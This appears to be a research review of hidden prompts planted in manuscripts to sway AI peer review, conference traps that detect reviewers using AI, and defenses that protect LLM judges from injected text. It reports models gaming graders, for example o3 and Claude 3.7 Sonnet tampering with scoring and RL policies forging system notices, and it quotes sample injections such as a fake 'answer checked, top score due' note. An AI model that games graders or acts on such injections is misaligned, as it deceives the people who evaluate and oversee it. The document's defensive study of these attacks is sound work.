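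In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin also counts 18 papers with prompts hidden in white text or microscopic fonts. Smithsonian magazine describes one prompt at the end of an abstract and another in a results section. Ten of the 18 papers contained instructions to write a positive review, three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a long list of review requirements, including strengths to emphasize and trivial weaknesses to mention, such as the formatting of figures.

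Seven of the papers used exactly the same words. Lin takes this as a sign that the prompts spread from author to author and that few people designed their own. A blog post, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces the idea to a Twitter post from November 2024 and a research paper from December 2024. Both were written to expose the weakness rather than exploit it.

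The count of 18 is a minimum. Lin searched for a few known phrases, so he would have missed prompts with different wording. An author could also hide a prompt in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Only the conferences can check for this, so the blog post includes a request that they scan their own submissions.

Lin's searches in July 2025 found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. *‘Give this paper a good review’* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they had turned up there by November 2026. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) describes one case, in which Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from a biomechanics journal after its authors confirmed that they had hidden instructions for an AI reviewer.

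### From an attempt to a higher score

The publication of a paper with a hidden prompt doesn't show that the prompt worked, because the journal might have accepted the paper anyway. The prompt can only matter if a reviewer gives the paper to a model, the software extracts the hidden text, the model follows it, and the reviewer keeps the result. Finding a prompt in a manuscript doesn't show that any of these steps happened. Controlled experiments have measured gains of zero to almost 4 points when nobody edits the model's review.

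The hidden prompts did not change a model's output when Lin explicitly asked it for a negative review or for critical comments.

Reports about other kinds of documents have the same limitation. Lin mentions job applicants who hide white-text instructions in their résumés to deceive automated screening, but he gives no figures. To measure an effect, the operator of a screening system would have to score the same résumé with and without the hidden text.

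Techdirt's *prompt injection* page carries an August 2026 story about a self-represented plaintiff who hid prompts in court filings and hid more after being caught. It also quotes an earlier warning from Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that invisible instructions could bias a court's AI summary of a brief. Such a summary could influence a decision even if no one assigns a score.

### How authors and organizers responded

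One author of an affected arXiv paper planned to withdraw it. Another author defended the practice as a counter to lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because a genuine trap would use an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, such as a request to review a different paper. All 18 papers instead contained requests for praise or acceptance. This is a good argument against the defense in general, but it doesn't show what any particular author intended.

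The organizers of ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference, took a similar view in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), calling it scientific misconduct to hide a prompt to get a favorable review. They did not accept the ban on reviewers using AI as an excuse. They compared the practice to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is at fault even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The statement explicitly allowed hidden prompts meant to detect AI use, and ICML used them a year later.

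### The trap at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 had two policies for reviewers. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organizers' account, reports that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one. Everyone under the strict policy had agreed not to use a model.

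The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two of them at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF for a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and copied the model's answer, the phrases would appear in the submitted review. A person checked every flagged review, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text.

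| Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 795 | Flagged reviews, about 1% of all reviews |
| 506 | Reviewers who wrote them |
| 51 | Reviewers flagged in more than half of their reviews |
| 398 | Flagged reviewers who were the reciprocal reviewer for a submission |
| 497 | Submissions rejected as a result, about 2% of the total |

A reciprocal reviewer is someone designated to review other papers in return for the conference considering a submission. The organizers rejected a submission if its reciprocal reviewer broke the rule. They first reported 506 reciprocal reviewers behind the 497 rejected papers, but later corrected the number to 398. The other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The organizers deleted all 795 reviews and removed the 51 repeat offenders from the reviewer pool.

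### Why a chance match is unlikely

Programs that detect AI-written text usually look for typical AI style, so they can wrongly flag people who write that way. ICML based its trap on a method that avoids this problem, which Rao, Kumar and colleagues describe in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*. An honest reviewer doesn't know which phrases the organizers drew, so the chance of a match depends on the random draw and not on any assumption about how people write.

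Suppose an honest review contains 10 of the 170,000 phrases. The probability that both of the paper's phrases are among those 10 is about (10/170,000)², or 3.5 in a billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, the expected number of false matches is about 0.0003. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging at least one review, as 0.0001 under the strict policy.

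Rao and colleagues had also tested the method on 38,050 human-written reviews from another conference, ICLR, and found no false positives. In those tests, the watermark was a made-up citation, a technical term or a set opening sentence. They hid the instruction in white text, a manipulated font or a different language, and the instruction worked best at the end of the last page.

### What the flagged reviews prove

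The ICML result is strong evidence that hidden text reaches deployed models and that they follow it, because no experimenter chose the model, the reviewer's prompt or the software that read the PDF. The trap was publicly known for almost the entire review period, yet it still caught hundreds of reviewers, some of whom later admitted the violation. An author's hidden prompt could reach a model in the same way.

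The organizers can't calculate a success rate from the 795 flagged reviews because they don't know how many reviewers uploaded a PDF. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The trap could still miss a reviewer who removed the hidden text, rewrote the model's answer or used a model that ignored the instruction.

Many violations apparently went undetected. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a later survey of 1,486 ICML reviewers, in which 22.5% of those under the strict policy said they had used a language model. Models may still have usually followed the hidden instruction, since the survey covered every kind of use, including some that would never expose a model to the PDF, and respondents to an anonymous survey may not represent all reviewers.

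The trap provides no evidence that hidden text raises scores. The instruction asked the model to include two harmless phrases, and a model that does so might still refuse to praise a weak paper. A reviewer might also copy the model's comments but choose the score themselves. Agarwal and colleagues don't report whether the flagged reviews gave unusual scores, and the instruction wouldn't have caused them because it didn't mention scores.

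ICML also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of the two policies. Dudík reports almost no effect on scores or final decisions, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. The experiment compared rules about AI use, and many people in both groups broke them. It didn't measure how an author's request for praise affects an AI reviewer.

A controlled experiment is a much more practical way to measure the effect of authors' prompts on scores than conference data. In principle, a conference could search submissions for such prompts, then compare the scores from reviewers flagged by its trap with those that other reviewers gave the same papers. But if one submission in 1,000 contained a prompt, the 795 flagged reviews would include only about one review of an affected paper.

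### Objections at NeurIPS 2026

In 2026 NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. It forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots, because this breaches confidentiality, but allows them to use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) covers the scientists' objections and the organizers' replies.

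Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objects that the trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some of the hidden prompts visible. When he found one in the first paper he was reviewing, he thought the authors had put it there and recommended rejection. He withdrew the recommendation after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading an online discussion about the trap. He warns that other reviewers may be rejecting papers for the same reason.

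Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's version of her own paper. She calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that may filter out some problematic reviews but doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure.

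The NeurIPS committee said it couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. It also said it had been replying to every reviewer who noticed one and telling them not to penalize the paper. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the ICML effort, called the method "viable and feasible" and said researchers had expressed overwhelming support. According to Shah, people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort.

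The committee's reply only partly answers Auer's practical objection, because a reviewer who quietly lowers the score instead of reporting the hidden prompt gets no explanation. Announcing that some hidden text comes from the organizers would protect innocent authors but also warn the reviewers the trap is meant to catch. ICML's trap still caught hundreds of people after it became public, so that drawback may be acceptable.

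A human reviewer could easily write "The claims of the paper", one of the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS. If NeurIPS used a few such phrases for many papers, a match would be much weaker evidence than at ICML. The committee has not explained how it decides which reviews to flag.

### A judge that receives unfiltered answers

The cases so far involve documents, but an AI agent's answer can also carry text aimed at its judge. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* presents BenchJack, an auditing program that looks for ways to get high scores on agent benchmarks without doing the tasks. It reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits passed nearly all tasks on nine of them, including all 500 on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. On the tenth, AgentBench, they passed 300 of 903.

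These rates are weak evidence about AI judges, because most of the ten benchmarks score with test programs or fixed scripts. The typical exploit overwrites a results file or alters the test software. The researchers list an AI judge only for WebArena, which pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without delimiters.

BenchJack passed all 812 WebArena tasks. Its exploit opened a local file in the agent's browser that contained the expected answers, then submitted them. For tasks with an AI judge, a fake model answered in the judge's place, so the 812 successes don't show whether forged text would fool the real judge.

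A coding agent then patched WebArena. Among other changes, it limited the answer's length, put the answer in tags and removed any copies of the closing tag. BenchJack's next exploit passed 52 of the 812 tasks by submitting one answer that listed every number from 0 to 999 along with words such as "yes" and "no". This exploited a simple text-matching rule, not the judge. After three rounds of patching, BenchJack found no working exploit. That is some evidence that the patched judge was harder to attack, but the audit reports no success rate for forged text before or after the patch.

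BenchJack's instructions also describe a formatting attack on the judge in CAR-bench, which was not among the ten benchmarks. The attack would use a hidden HTML comment, written as an evaluation note, to claim that the agent had followed every policy. The example is realistic, but the audit gives no rate for it either.

### Models that exploit their own graders

The audit shows that a benchmark can be exploited, but the researchers say they did not test whether leading models would use these exploits during an ordinary evaluation.

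Models have exploited code and files to manipulate graders other than AI judges, without being told to. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying solutions from the project's history. It also cites the evaluation group METR, which observed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaming the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. The models' methods included inspecting the running program and replacing parts of it.

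The collapsed training run that Zhao and colleagues reported is the clearest case with an AI judge, because nobody had planted the short openers, such as "Solution", that the policy produced. But these openers did not imitate a template or a system message.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant forged system notices in their policy's training data, but that policy had just 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model that detects it is being graded might produce forged notices without planted examples.

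None of these cases shows a released model forging a delimiter or a system message to influence an AI judge. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest what might happen if a model started to exploit its judge's weaknesses in training. The researchers repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one of the planted patterns, as a developer might after noticing a trick. In all four, the policy came to exploit a different pattern.

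The policy may also switch from the first trick to another without any intervention. In four runs with only two planted patterns, the policy produced one pattern more often, but the judge accepted the other more readily. The more frequent pattern took hold first in all four runs, but the other had replaced it by the end of training in three. GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so a trick no longer scores much above average once most of the group uses it. Only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can then spread. A developer who finds the first trick in the logs therefore can't assume that the policy will keep using it.

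## Which cleaning and separation steps work

A filter that removes one known trick leaves authors, and models in training, free to find another. An operator can do better by closing off a whole class of tricks at each point between submission and score. The eight steps below follow that order. Some have exact effects that the operator can check by running the software. Others only make a model more likely to respect a boundary, so experiments are needed to measure how well they work. No experiment described here tests all eight steps together on a judge.

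### Compare the extracted text with the page

This step applies to PDFs and other formatted documents, and it has to come first because extraction discards the styling. A program extracts the text, turns each page into an image, reads the image with character-recognition software, and lists the words that appear in only one of the two versions. White letters, text beyond the edge of the page and remapped fonts should all produce a mismatch. The comparison would miss a request for praise in ordinary black type or a manipulated figure.

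Honest documents produce mismatches too. Character recognition misreads formulas, scanned pages often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and ICML and NeurIPS have themselves planted hidden instructions in papers. A mismatch alone is therefore reason for a person to check the document, but not to reject it. The operator could instead give the judge only the recognized text. This would keep hidden words from the judge, but authors might lose marks for formulas that the software misread.

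Giving a model both versions and expecting it to notice the difference is less reliable. The reviewing system MLR missed most hidden instructions this way. No experiment described here measures how often an explicit comparison catches hidden text or raises a false alarm.

### Search a normalized copy

NFKC makes disguised strings easier to find, but it also changes legitimate text, such as turning 2⁵ into 25. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes software that cleans up scanned books and avoids this problem by making two versions of the text. Readers get the milder version, which uses NFC and keeps quotation marks, ligatures and accents intact. The harsher version uses NFKC, plain quotation marks and uniform spaces. The software uses it only to check whether two passages match and never stores it. A judge's operator could similarly give the judge the milder version and have a filter search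 the harsher one for copies of the template's delimiters.

The searchable copy can be cleaned even more aggressively, since nobody has to read it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes the cleaning steps of a detector for AI-written text. The program first replaces look-alike letters using a table, because normalization would leave them unchanged. It then simplifies punctuation, splits characters into their parts, deletes accents and other combining marks, removes every character in Unicode's Format category, and collapses repeated spaces. These steps remove tag characters and zero-width characters, but they also turn "résumé" into "resume" and delete some Hindi vowel signs. The detector worked best when it trained on raw text and cleaned only the text it had to classify, because cleaning the training data removed the disguised examples it needed to learn from.

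Order matters within this step as well. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on preparing text for linguistic research, gives the example of the trademark emoji, which NFKC turns into the letters TM. A program that converts emoji to their names therefore has to run before NFKC.

Differences between the raw and normalized versions are useful evidence of tampering. *Unvalidated Trust* proposes logging every character that normalization drops or replaces and raising an alert if control or format characters disappear. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) proposes looking for mixed alphabets within single words and keeping separate rules for each script. This would flag an English word with one Cyrillic letter but allow a Russian essay that quotes English words. Neither paper tests its proposal on judges.

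A scanner of this kind finds only the encodings it was built to detect. The one in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of payments by AI agents, caught look-alike letters, zero-width characters, full-width letters and HTML codes. It missed instructions in Base64 (a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits) and in the percent codes used in web addresses. Its false alarms came mainly from Hebrew policy text, code blocks that mention payments, and numbered tutorial steps. Exam answers often contain code and numbered steps, so a grader's operator should respond to an alarm by checking the answer more closely, never by deducting marks.

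### Delete invisible characters only where they do nothing

Deleting every invisible character removes any message they encode, but many of these characters change the visible text around them. Deleting the zero-width joiner between a woman emoji and a laptop emoji splits a single picture of a woman at a computer into two pictures. Deletion also breaks some flags and misspells words in Persian and several other languages. Thai, Khmer and Burmese are written without spaces between words, and a zero-width space can mark where a line may break. *Institutional Books* deletes zero-width spaces anyway, because scanning software inserts them inconsistently. A broken emoji hardly matters in a maths answer, but a misspelled word could lower a Persian pupil's mark.

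Narrower rules avoid most of this damage. The operator can keep joiners where they affect the neighboring letters or emoji, keep tag characters only inside valid flags, and allow at most one variation selector after a character it can modify. A selector acts only on the character just before it, so the third rule would delete almost all of the 800 selectors in one of Gao's suffixes without changing how any legitimate text looks. The program should log what it deletes but keep that information out of the judge's prompt, because hints about hidden characters made some models in Graves's experiment more likely to decode them.

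This step has to come before any search for forged markers. If an author puts a zero-width space inside a closing tag, a filter that looks for the exact tag will miss it, and deleting the space afterwards would restore the tag. Deletion can also bring a letter and a separate accent together, so the program should apply NFC again at the end.

### Neutralize role markers

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, a security framework for AI assistants, describes a cleaner with five operations in a fixed order:

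1. Replace control characters with a visible symbol.
2. Remove characters that override the writing direction.
3. Remove zero-width characters.
4. Put a label before any line that starts with a role name and a colon, to mark it as user content.
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, so that the line can't close a code block.

The third operation correctly comes before the fourth, since an author could otherwise hide a role name by splitting it with a zero-width space. But the design doesn't remove tag characters or variation selectors, and it doesn't look for Cyrillic letters in a role name. Any later step that deletes zero-width characters would undo the fifth operation. As Metere describes it, the first operation replaces every control character except the tab. That includes line breaks, so the last two operations would have only one line to check. The code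 may handle line breaks differently.

Metere tested the software with ordinary program tests, which check whether functions return the expected text but don't measure whether forgeries mislead a model less often. The step does little harm to honest writers, since a pupil who writes a dialogue with role names only gets some extra labels. But it can't stop a note that sounds like the grading system and has no role name in front of it.

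### Escape last

Escaping should be the last step that rewrites the response, because any later change can recreate what the escaping function removed. Suppose the pupil from the first section writes the closing tag with full-width angle brackets:

| Order | After the first operation | After the second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Escape, then NFKC | Unchanged, because the function doesn't look for full-width brackets | A real closing tag with ordinary brackets |
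| NFKC, then escape | A closing tag with ordinary brackets | HTML codes that a tag parser reads as text |

If the operator applies NFKC only to a searchable copy, a full-width tag stays in the text the judge reads. A tag parser would ignore it, but a model might not. The program should therefore rewrite or flag any tag the search finds.

Deleting forged tags is riskier than escaping them, because a pupil could put one closing tag inside another so that removing the inner tag joins the two halves of the outer one. Escaping every bracket avoids this problem, while a program that deletes tags has to repeat the search until it finds none.

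Escaping has to match the template's syntax. Rashidi's Handlebars test showed that HTML escaping leaves headings and colon labels untouched, so a template that uses Markdown headings needs a function that escapes hashes. Even correct escaping doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the text as content, as Choi and colleagues found with escaped JSON records.

Encoding the entire response in Base64 would go further, since no tag, heading or label would remain in the encoded text. But the judge would have to decode the response before grading it, and any decoding mistake would count against an honest author. None of the experiments described here tests this on a judge.

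### Tokenize the response separately

An operator who runs an open model can tokenize the response separately from the template, with reserved tokens disabled, and then join the two token sequences. This prevents typed text from becoming a real role marker, provided the method also covers tool-protocol tokens, which the usual option often misses. The method made forged turns much less effective on three of the four open models that Zhan and colleagues tested.

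This step leaves honest text intact. If a pupil mentions a role marker in an answer about chatbots, the judge still receives the same characters. The step doesn't remove imitation markers made of ordinary tokens, and customers of hosted models can't control it.

### Enclose the response in fresh delimiters

A nonce is a random string that the program generates for each request and puts in the delimiters. An author who doesn't know it can't write an exact copy of the closing delimiter. This defense suits judges well because the program can generate the nonce after the author has submitted the response. It can also check whether the string occurs in the response and generate a new one if it does. In reinforcement learning, the policy likewise finishes its response before the nonce exists, so it can't learn the nonce.

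Choi and colleagues also asked their six models the same questions about tool results containing six-character nonces. In JSON records, they added the nonce as a suffix to every field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right suffix. In web pages, they replaced the numbers that identify buttons with nonces. They also tested stripping, which deletes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. The ranges cover the six models.

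| Defense | Attack success, JSON | Accuracy without attack, JSON | Attack success, web page | Accuracy without attack, web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Nonce, attacker doesn't guess | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Nonce, attacker guesses correctly | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 60.0–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Stripping | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

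On web pages, the nonce protects only as long as it stays secret. On every model that had resisted some of the original attacks, guessing the nonce correctly made the attack more successful than it was without a defense. On Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was 33.3% without a defense and 73.3% when the attacker had the right nonce. Perhaps the models treat an identifier that looks random as more trustworthy.

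In JSON, the attack failed even when it used the right nonce, so the nonce's secrecy can't be what protected the models. The added instruction may have made them attend more to the record's structure. Choi and colleagues didn't test the instruction without the nonce, so its share of the effect is unknown.

An attacker is very unlikely to guess a random nonce, since six lowercase letters or digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations (36⁶). A leak is more likely, for instance if a school shows pupils an explanation from the judge that contains the delimiter. Using a new nonce for each request makes a leaked one useless.

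The nonce barely reduced most models' accuracy in JSON, but Opus 4.5 lost 7 points and Sonnet 4.5 lost 5. Stripping reduced accuracy much more, by 10 to 17 points in JSON and 17 to 31 points on web pages, because legitimate fields also contain web addresses, file paths and other structured text. The loss would be even larger for a maths grader. If a pupil correctly writes 2(3 + 4) = 14 and the program strips the parentheses, the judge receives 23 + 4 = 14.

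Nonces worked less well when GPT-5.2 had to complete whole tasks as an agent. The success rate of false-data attacks fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. In the attacks that still worked, the attacker added an entry to a list, such as a fake payment in an account history. The agent included the entry in its total even though the entry lacked the right nonce. A false statement inside a response could influence a judge in the same way, even if it doesn't appear to come from outside the response.

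### Accept only a strictly formatted verdict

In the last step, the parser reads the verdict from a dedicated field and accepts only a whole number in the allowed range, so a score the judge quotes in its reasoning has no effect. In Gros and Gleave's rating test, most judges became much harder to fool when the parser read the last bracketed number instead of the first. A dedicated field should be even safer because the parser can't mistake a score quoted at the end of the reasoning for the verdict, but none of the studies measures it under attack.

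Strict parsing can hurt honest authors if the judge often gets the format wrong. Recording such an output as 0, as OpenAI's grading service does, penalizes the author for the judge's mistake. Rerunning the judge is fairer, but an author who can provoke invalid outputs would get extra chances at a lucky score, so a person should grade the response after one or two failures. No parser can help if a false claim in the response leads the judge to put a 10 in the right field.

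### The worked example after cleaning

The pupil who thinks that water boils at 50 degrees typed the answer into a form, so there is no page to compare. The forged tags consist of ordinary ASCII characters, which normalization and the removal of invisible characters leave alone. They aren't reserved tokens either. Escaping and the new delimiters do change the prompt:

```
1  Score the answer between the markers containing k4t9zq from 1 to 10.
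2  Question: At what temperature does water boil at sea level?
3  [opening marker with k4t9zq]
4  Water boils at 50 degrees Celsius.
5  [the pupil's closing tag, with its brackets as HTML codes]
6  [note in the style of the grading system: answer checked, top score due]
7  [the pupil's opening tag, with its brackets as HTML codes]
8  [closing marker with k4t9zq]
9  Return one whole number from 1 to 10 in the score field.
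```

Strict software would now correctly assign lines 4 to 7 to the pupil, but the note on line 6 is unchanged. No cleaning step can safely delete it, because a program can't reliably tell a false claim about grading from an honest sentence such as "I checked this by substituting x = 2". The judge has to recognize that the note proves nothing and compare the answer with the facts.

### Eight defenses on judges

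RobustJudge is the only source in this section that directly compares such defenses on judges. Li, Xu and colleagues tested eight defenses on machine translation, where attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time without a defense.

| Defense | Attack success | Change in points | Honest judging preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenization | 16.8% | −42.9 | 29.7% |
| Perplexity filter on short passages | 21.7% | −38.1 | 40.0% |
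| Separate language model as detector | 27.3% | −32.4 | 66.7% |
| Perplexity filter on the whole response | 27.7% | −32.0 | 43.3% |
| StruQ format without training | 59.8% | −6.5 | 84.1% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | +1.4 | 93.4% |
| Warning about manipulation | 61.8% | +2.1 | 93.0% |
| Instructions repeated after the response | 63.8% | +4.1 | 92.2% |

Adding delimiters gave no measurable protection. Attack success rose slightly, but the rise was well within the variation between the six translation directions (standard deviation 2.9 points). The warning and the repeated instructions did no better.

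Re-tokenization disrupts the attack text by breaking words into smaller pieces than the tokenizer normally would. It stopped the most attacks but reached only 29.7% on a measure of how well the judge's scores for unattacked responses stay the same. Encoding forged role markers as ordinary subwords is a different step, which leaves the rest of the response unchanged.

For the three detectors, the last column gives the share of honest responses they let through. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and both versions blocked more than half of the honest responses. Some of the translations involve Yoruba, which may get low probabilities from a model trained on little of it. Even the separate language model, which Li, Xu and colleagues consider the best compromise, blocked a third of the honest responses.

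The study ranks the defenses by the average of two failures, the attack success rate and the loss of honest judging. The language-model detector has the best (lowest) score, at 30.3%. A judge without any defense loses no honest judging, so its score would be half its 59.7% attack success rate, or 29.9%. By this measure, using no defense was slightly better than using any of the eight defenses. An operator who expects few attacks has even more reason to avoid defenses that block honest work.

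The attackers did not adapt to the defenses, so the results may also overstate the protection. An attacker who knew about a perplexity filter could write a fluent false claim with perplexity too low for the filter to flag.

### Why delimiters helped agents more

In *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work in a computer terminal, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrapped everything the agent read in delimiters that named its source, such as a file. This lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 25.7%. A warning not to follow injected instructions lowered it to 14.3%.

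Both defenses failed on RobustJudge's judges, so the wording of the delimiters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An agent can ignore a command in a file and still finish its task, but a judge has to read the response closely and let it influence the score. The two studies also used different models and attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, which left more room for improvement. Both studies fixed their attacks in advance.

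The delimiters had a cost as well. Gemma-3-12B completed 18.3 points fewer of its tasks with them, and GPT-4o-mini 3.6 points fewer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried paraphrasing untrusted text before the agent read it. This lowered attack success by 16.3 points on average, but raised it slightly on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Paraphrasing is even less suitable for a judge, because it changes the text the judge is supposed to evaluate.

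### Delimiters that change with each request

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) compared choosing delimiters at random from a fixed pool of 84 with generating a new pair for every request. Each delimiter in a new pair contained 24 characters computed from the time, a session number and a random string. The targets were chat models, not judges.

One attack combined disguised spelling with a claim of urgency. New delimiters lowered its success rate from 88% to 38% on Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 45% to 38% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

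The improvement on Llama probably had little to do with secrecy. The attack was a fixed text that didn't try to copy a delimiter, so the smaller pool gave it no advantage. The new delimiters also looked different from the old ones, and a long, conspicuous string may have made the boundary easier for Llama to detect. A fair test of secrecy would keep the delimiter style the same and give the attacker the right string in some of the trials, as Choi and colleagues did.

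Another attack told the model to repeat the delimiters, and it always did, whether they were new or from the pool. Using a new pair for each request limits the damage to that request, but operators should also remove the delimiters from any of the judge's explanations they publish.

### Training a model to respect the boundary

StruQ, a defense from 2025, uses delimiters to separate instructions from data in the prompt, filters copies of those delimiters out of the data, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. RobustJudge used the prompt format and the filter without the training, and attack success fell by only 6.5 points, with a standard deviation of 8.7.

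Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, tested fully trained StruQ and a method of their own that needs less compute on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method adds four tokens to the vocabulary to mark the start and end of the instructions and of the data. Training changes only these tokens' vectors.

About half of the training examples contain an injected instruction. For each of these, the method minimizes

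L = −log p(y⁺ | x) − 0.3 · log σ(0.1 · [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]),

where x is the prompt with the new tokens, y⁺ is the reply the original model gives without the attack, and y⁻ is the reply it gives when the attack works. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term teaches the model to answer as if there were no attack, and the second makes the normal reply more likely than the hijacked one. Examples without an attack use only the first term.

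The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. AlpacaFarm and SEP are collections of tasks with injected instructions. The last column gives the share of ordinary AlpacaFarm answers that a GPT-4o judge preferred to a reference model's.

| Defense | Attack success, AlpacaFarm | Attack success, SEP | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 75.0% | 31.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the data | 60.6% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
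| StruQ with full training | 0.0% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Trained delimiter tokens | 0.0% | 2.0% | 31.0% |

The tokens' position mattered. For a version trained with only the first term, attacks on AlpacaFarm succeeded 23.1% of the time with all four tokens at the start of the prompt, but 0.5% of the time with the tokens at the actual boundaries. The model had evidently learned to use them as boundaries and not just as a general signal to be careful.

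The researchers also let an attacker with full knowledge of the defense forge the delimiters in five ways. The best forgery succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on any model. But training included the same five kinds of forgery, so the test provides little evidence of how well the tokens would resist a new kind.

Applying this to judges would require different training data. The attacks in these experiments are commands, while many strings that fool judges are false reports that someone has already checked the answer. A developer could use such reports as attacks and the judge's verdict on the unaltered answer as y⁺. It is an open question whether the trained judge would also resist false reports worded differently from those in its training data.

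### Detecting a confused model

Edelman and colleagues tried to detect forged messages by checking which speaker the model attributes each message to. The software that runs the model always has a record of the true source, so any mismatch is a warning sign.

The first method was to ask the model directly. This worked on ordinary forgeries, because the model misattributed part of a tool result only if a forgery had fooled it. But it required extra work from the model, and attackers could evade it by adding an instruction about how to answer the question. Gemma 4 31B's answers then revealed almost none of the attacks, and Qwen3.5-27B's revealed only 25%.

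Their second method uses probes like those of Ye and colleagues, which estimate whether the model takes each token to be part of a tool result. The best probes were trained on conversations filled with random tokens, where only the real role markers indicated the source. These probes separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly, including forgeries that the direct question had missed. They also outperformed classifiers trained on examples of attacks when the false alarm rate was at most 1%.

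However, the evasive forgeries were written to get past the question, and an attacker who knew about the probes might evade them too. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which customers of hosted models don't have. They could detect a judge that mistakes the pupil's note for a message from the school, but not one that correctly attributes the note to the pupil and believes it anyway.

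### Conflicts between defenses

Adding more defenses can make a system worse. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 combinations of 13 agent defenses on AgentDojo. One combination of four stopped every standard attack, but the agent completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 80% without a defense. Combining delimiters with a restricted set of tools let 0.4% of attacks through, and the agent completed 77.5% of its tasks.

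Interactions between the defenses caused 30 of the larger combination's 38 failures on ordinary tasks, often because of the order in which the defenses ran. One defense added an eight-character marker to untrusted text, and a second deleted anything that looked like a command but skipped text shorter than eight characters. When an agent had to copy the title "Help me", the marker made the title long enough for the second defense to examine, and it deleted "Help". Running the second defense first preserved the title. In another task, the marker changed a file's number from 3 to a longer string, and the agent could no longer find the file. The same marker on a maths answer of 3 could make a judge decide that the answer doesn't match the reference.

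A cleaner can also delete another defense's delimiters. In one task, only 18 of 26 tool results still had their delimiters after cleaning. The fix was to clean only the text between the delimiters and then put them back. This is a good reason to add a judge's nonce delimiters after all the cleaning. Even then, a cleaner that deletes commands is unsuitable for a judge, because an honest solution may contain commands such as "add 3 to both sides".

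Chen and colleagues also tailored attacks to three of the combinations. These succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for standard attacks. The four-defense combination did no better than the pair, as tailored attacks succeeded 8% of the time against each. An automated search with up to five attempts per task found at least one successful attack on each combination. Low success rates for fixed attacks, such as those in RobustJudge's table, may rise once attackers learn which defenses a judge uses.

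### Which step closes which attack

| Attack family | Step that closes it | Strength of evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged role markers that become reserved tokens | Tokenize the response separately with reserved tokens disabled | Strong: exact tokenizer checks, plus large effects on three of four open models used as agents | Imitations in ordinary text; hosted models whose tokenizer the operator can't control |
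| Forged role markers in ordinary text | No complete fix; trained boundaries and role probes help | Moderate for chat models and agents, with limited tests of adaptive attackers; none for judges | New spellings, and notes that merely sound official |
| Closing delimiters | Escape last, then add delimiters with a fresh nonce | Strong that exact copies fail; weak that judges respect the boundary, since plain delimiters didn't help in RobustJudge | Approximate copies and false claims inside the response |
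| Invisible characters | Delete them wherever they have no visible function | Strong: exact software checks | The few characters that emoji and some scripts need |
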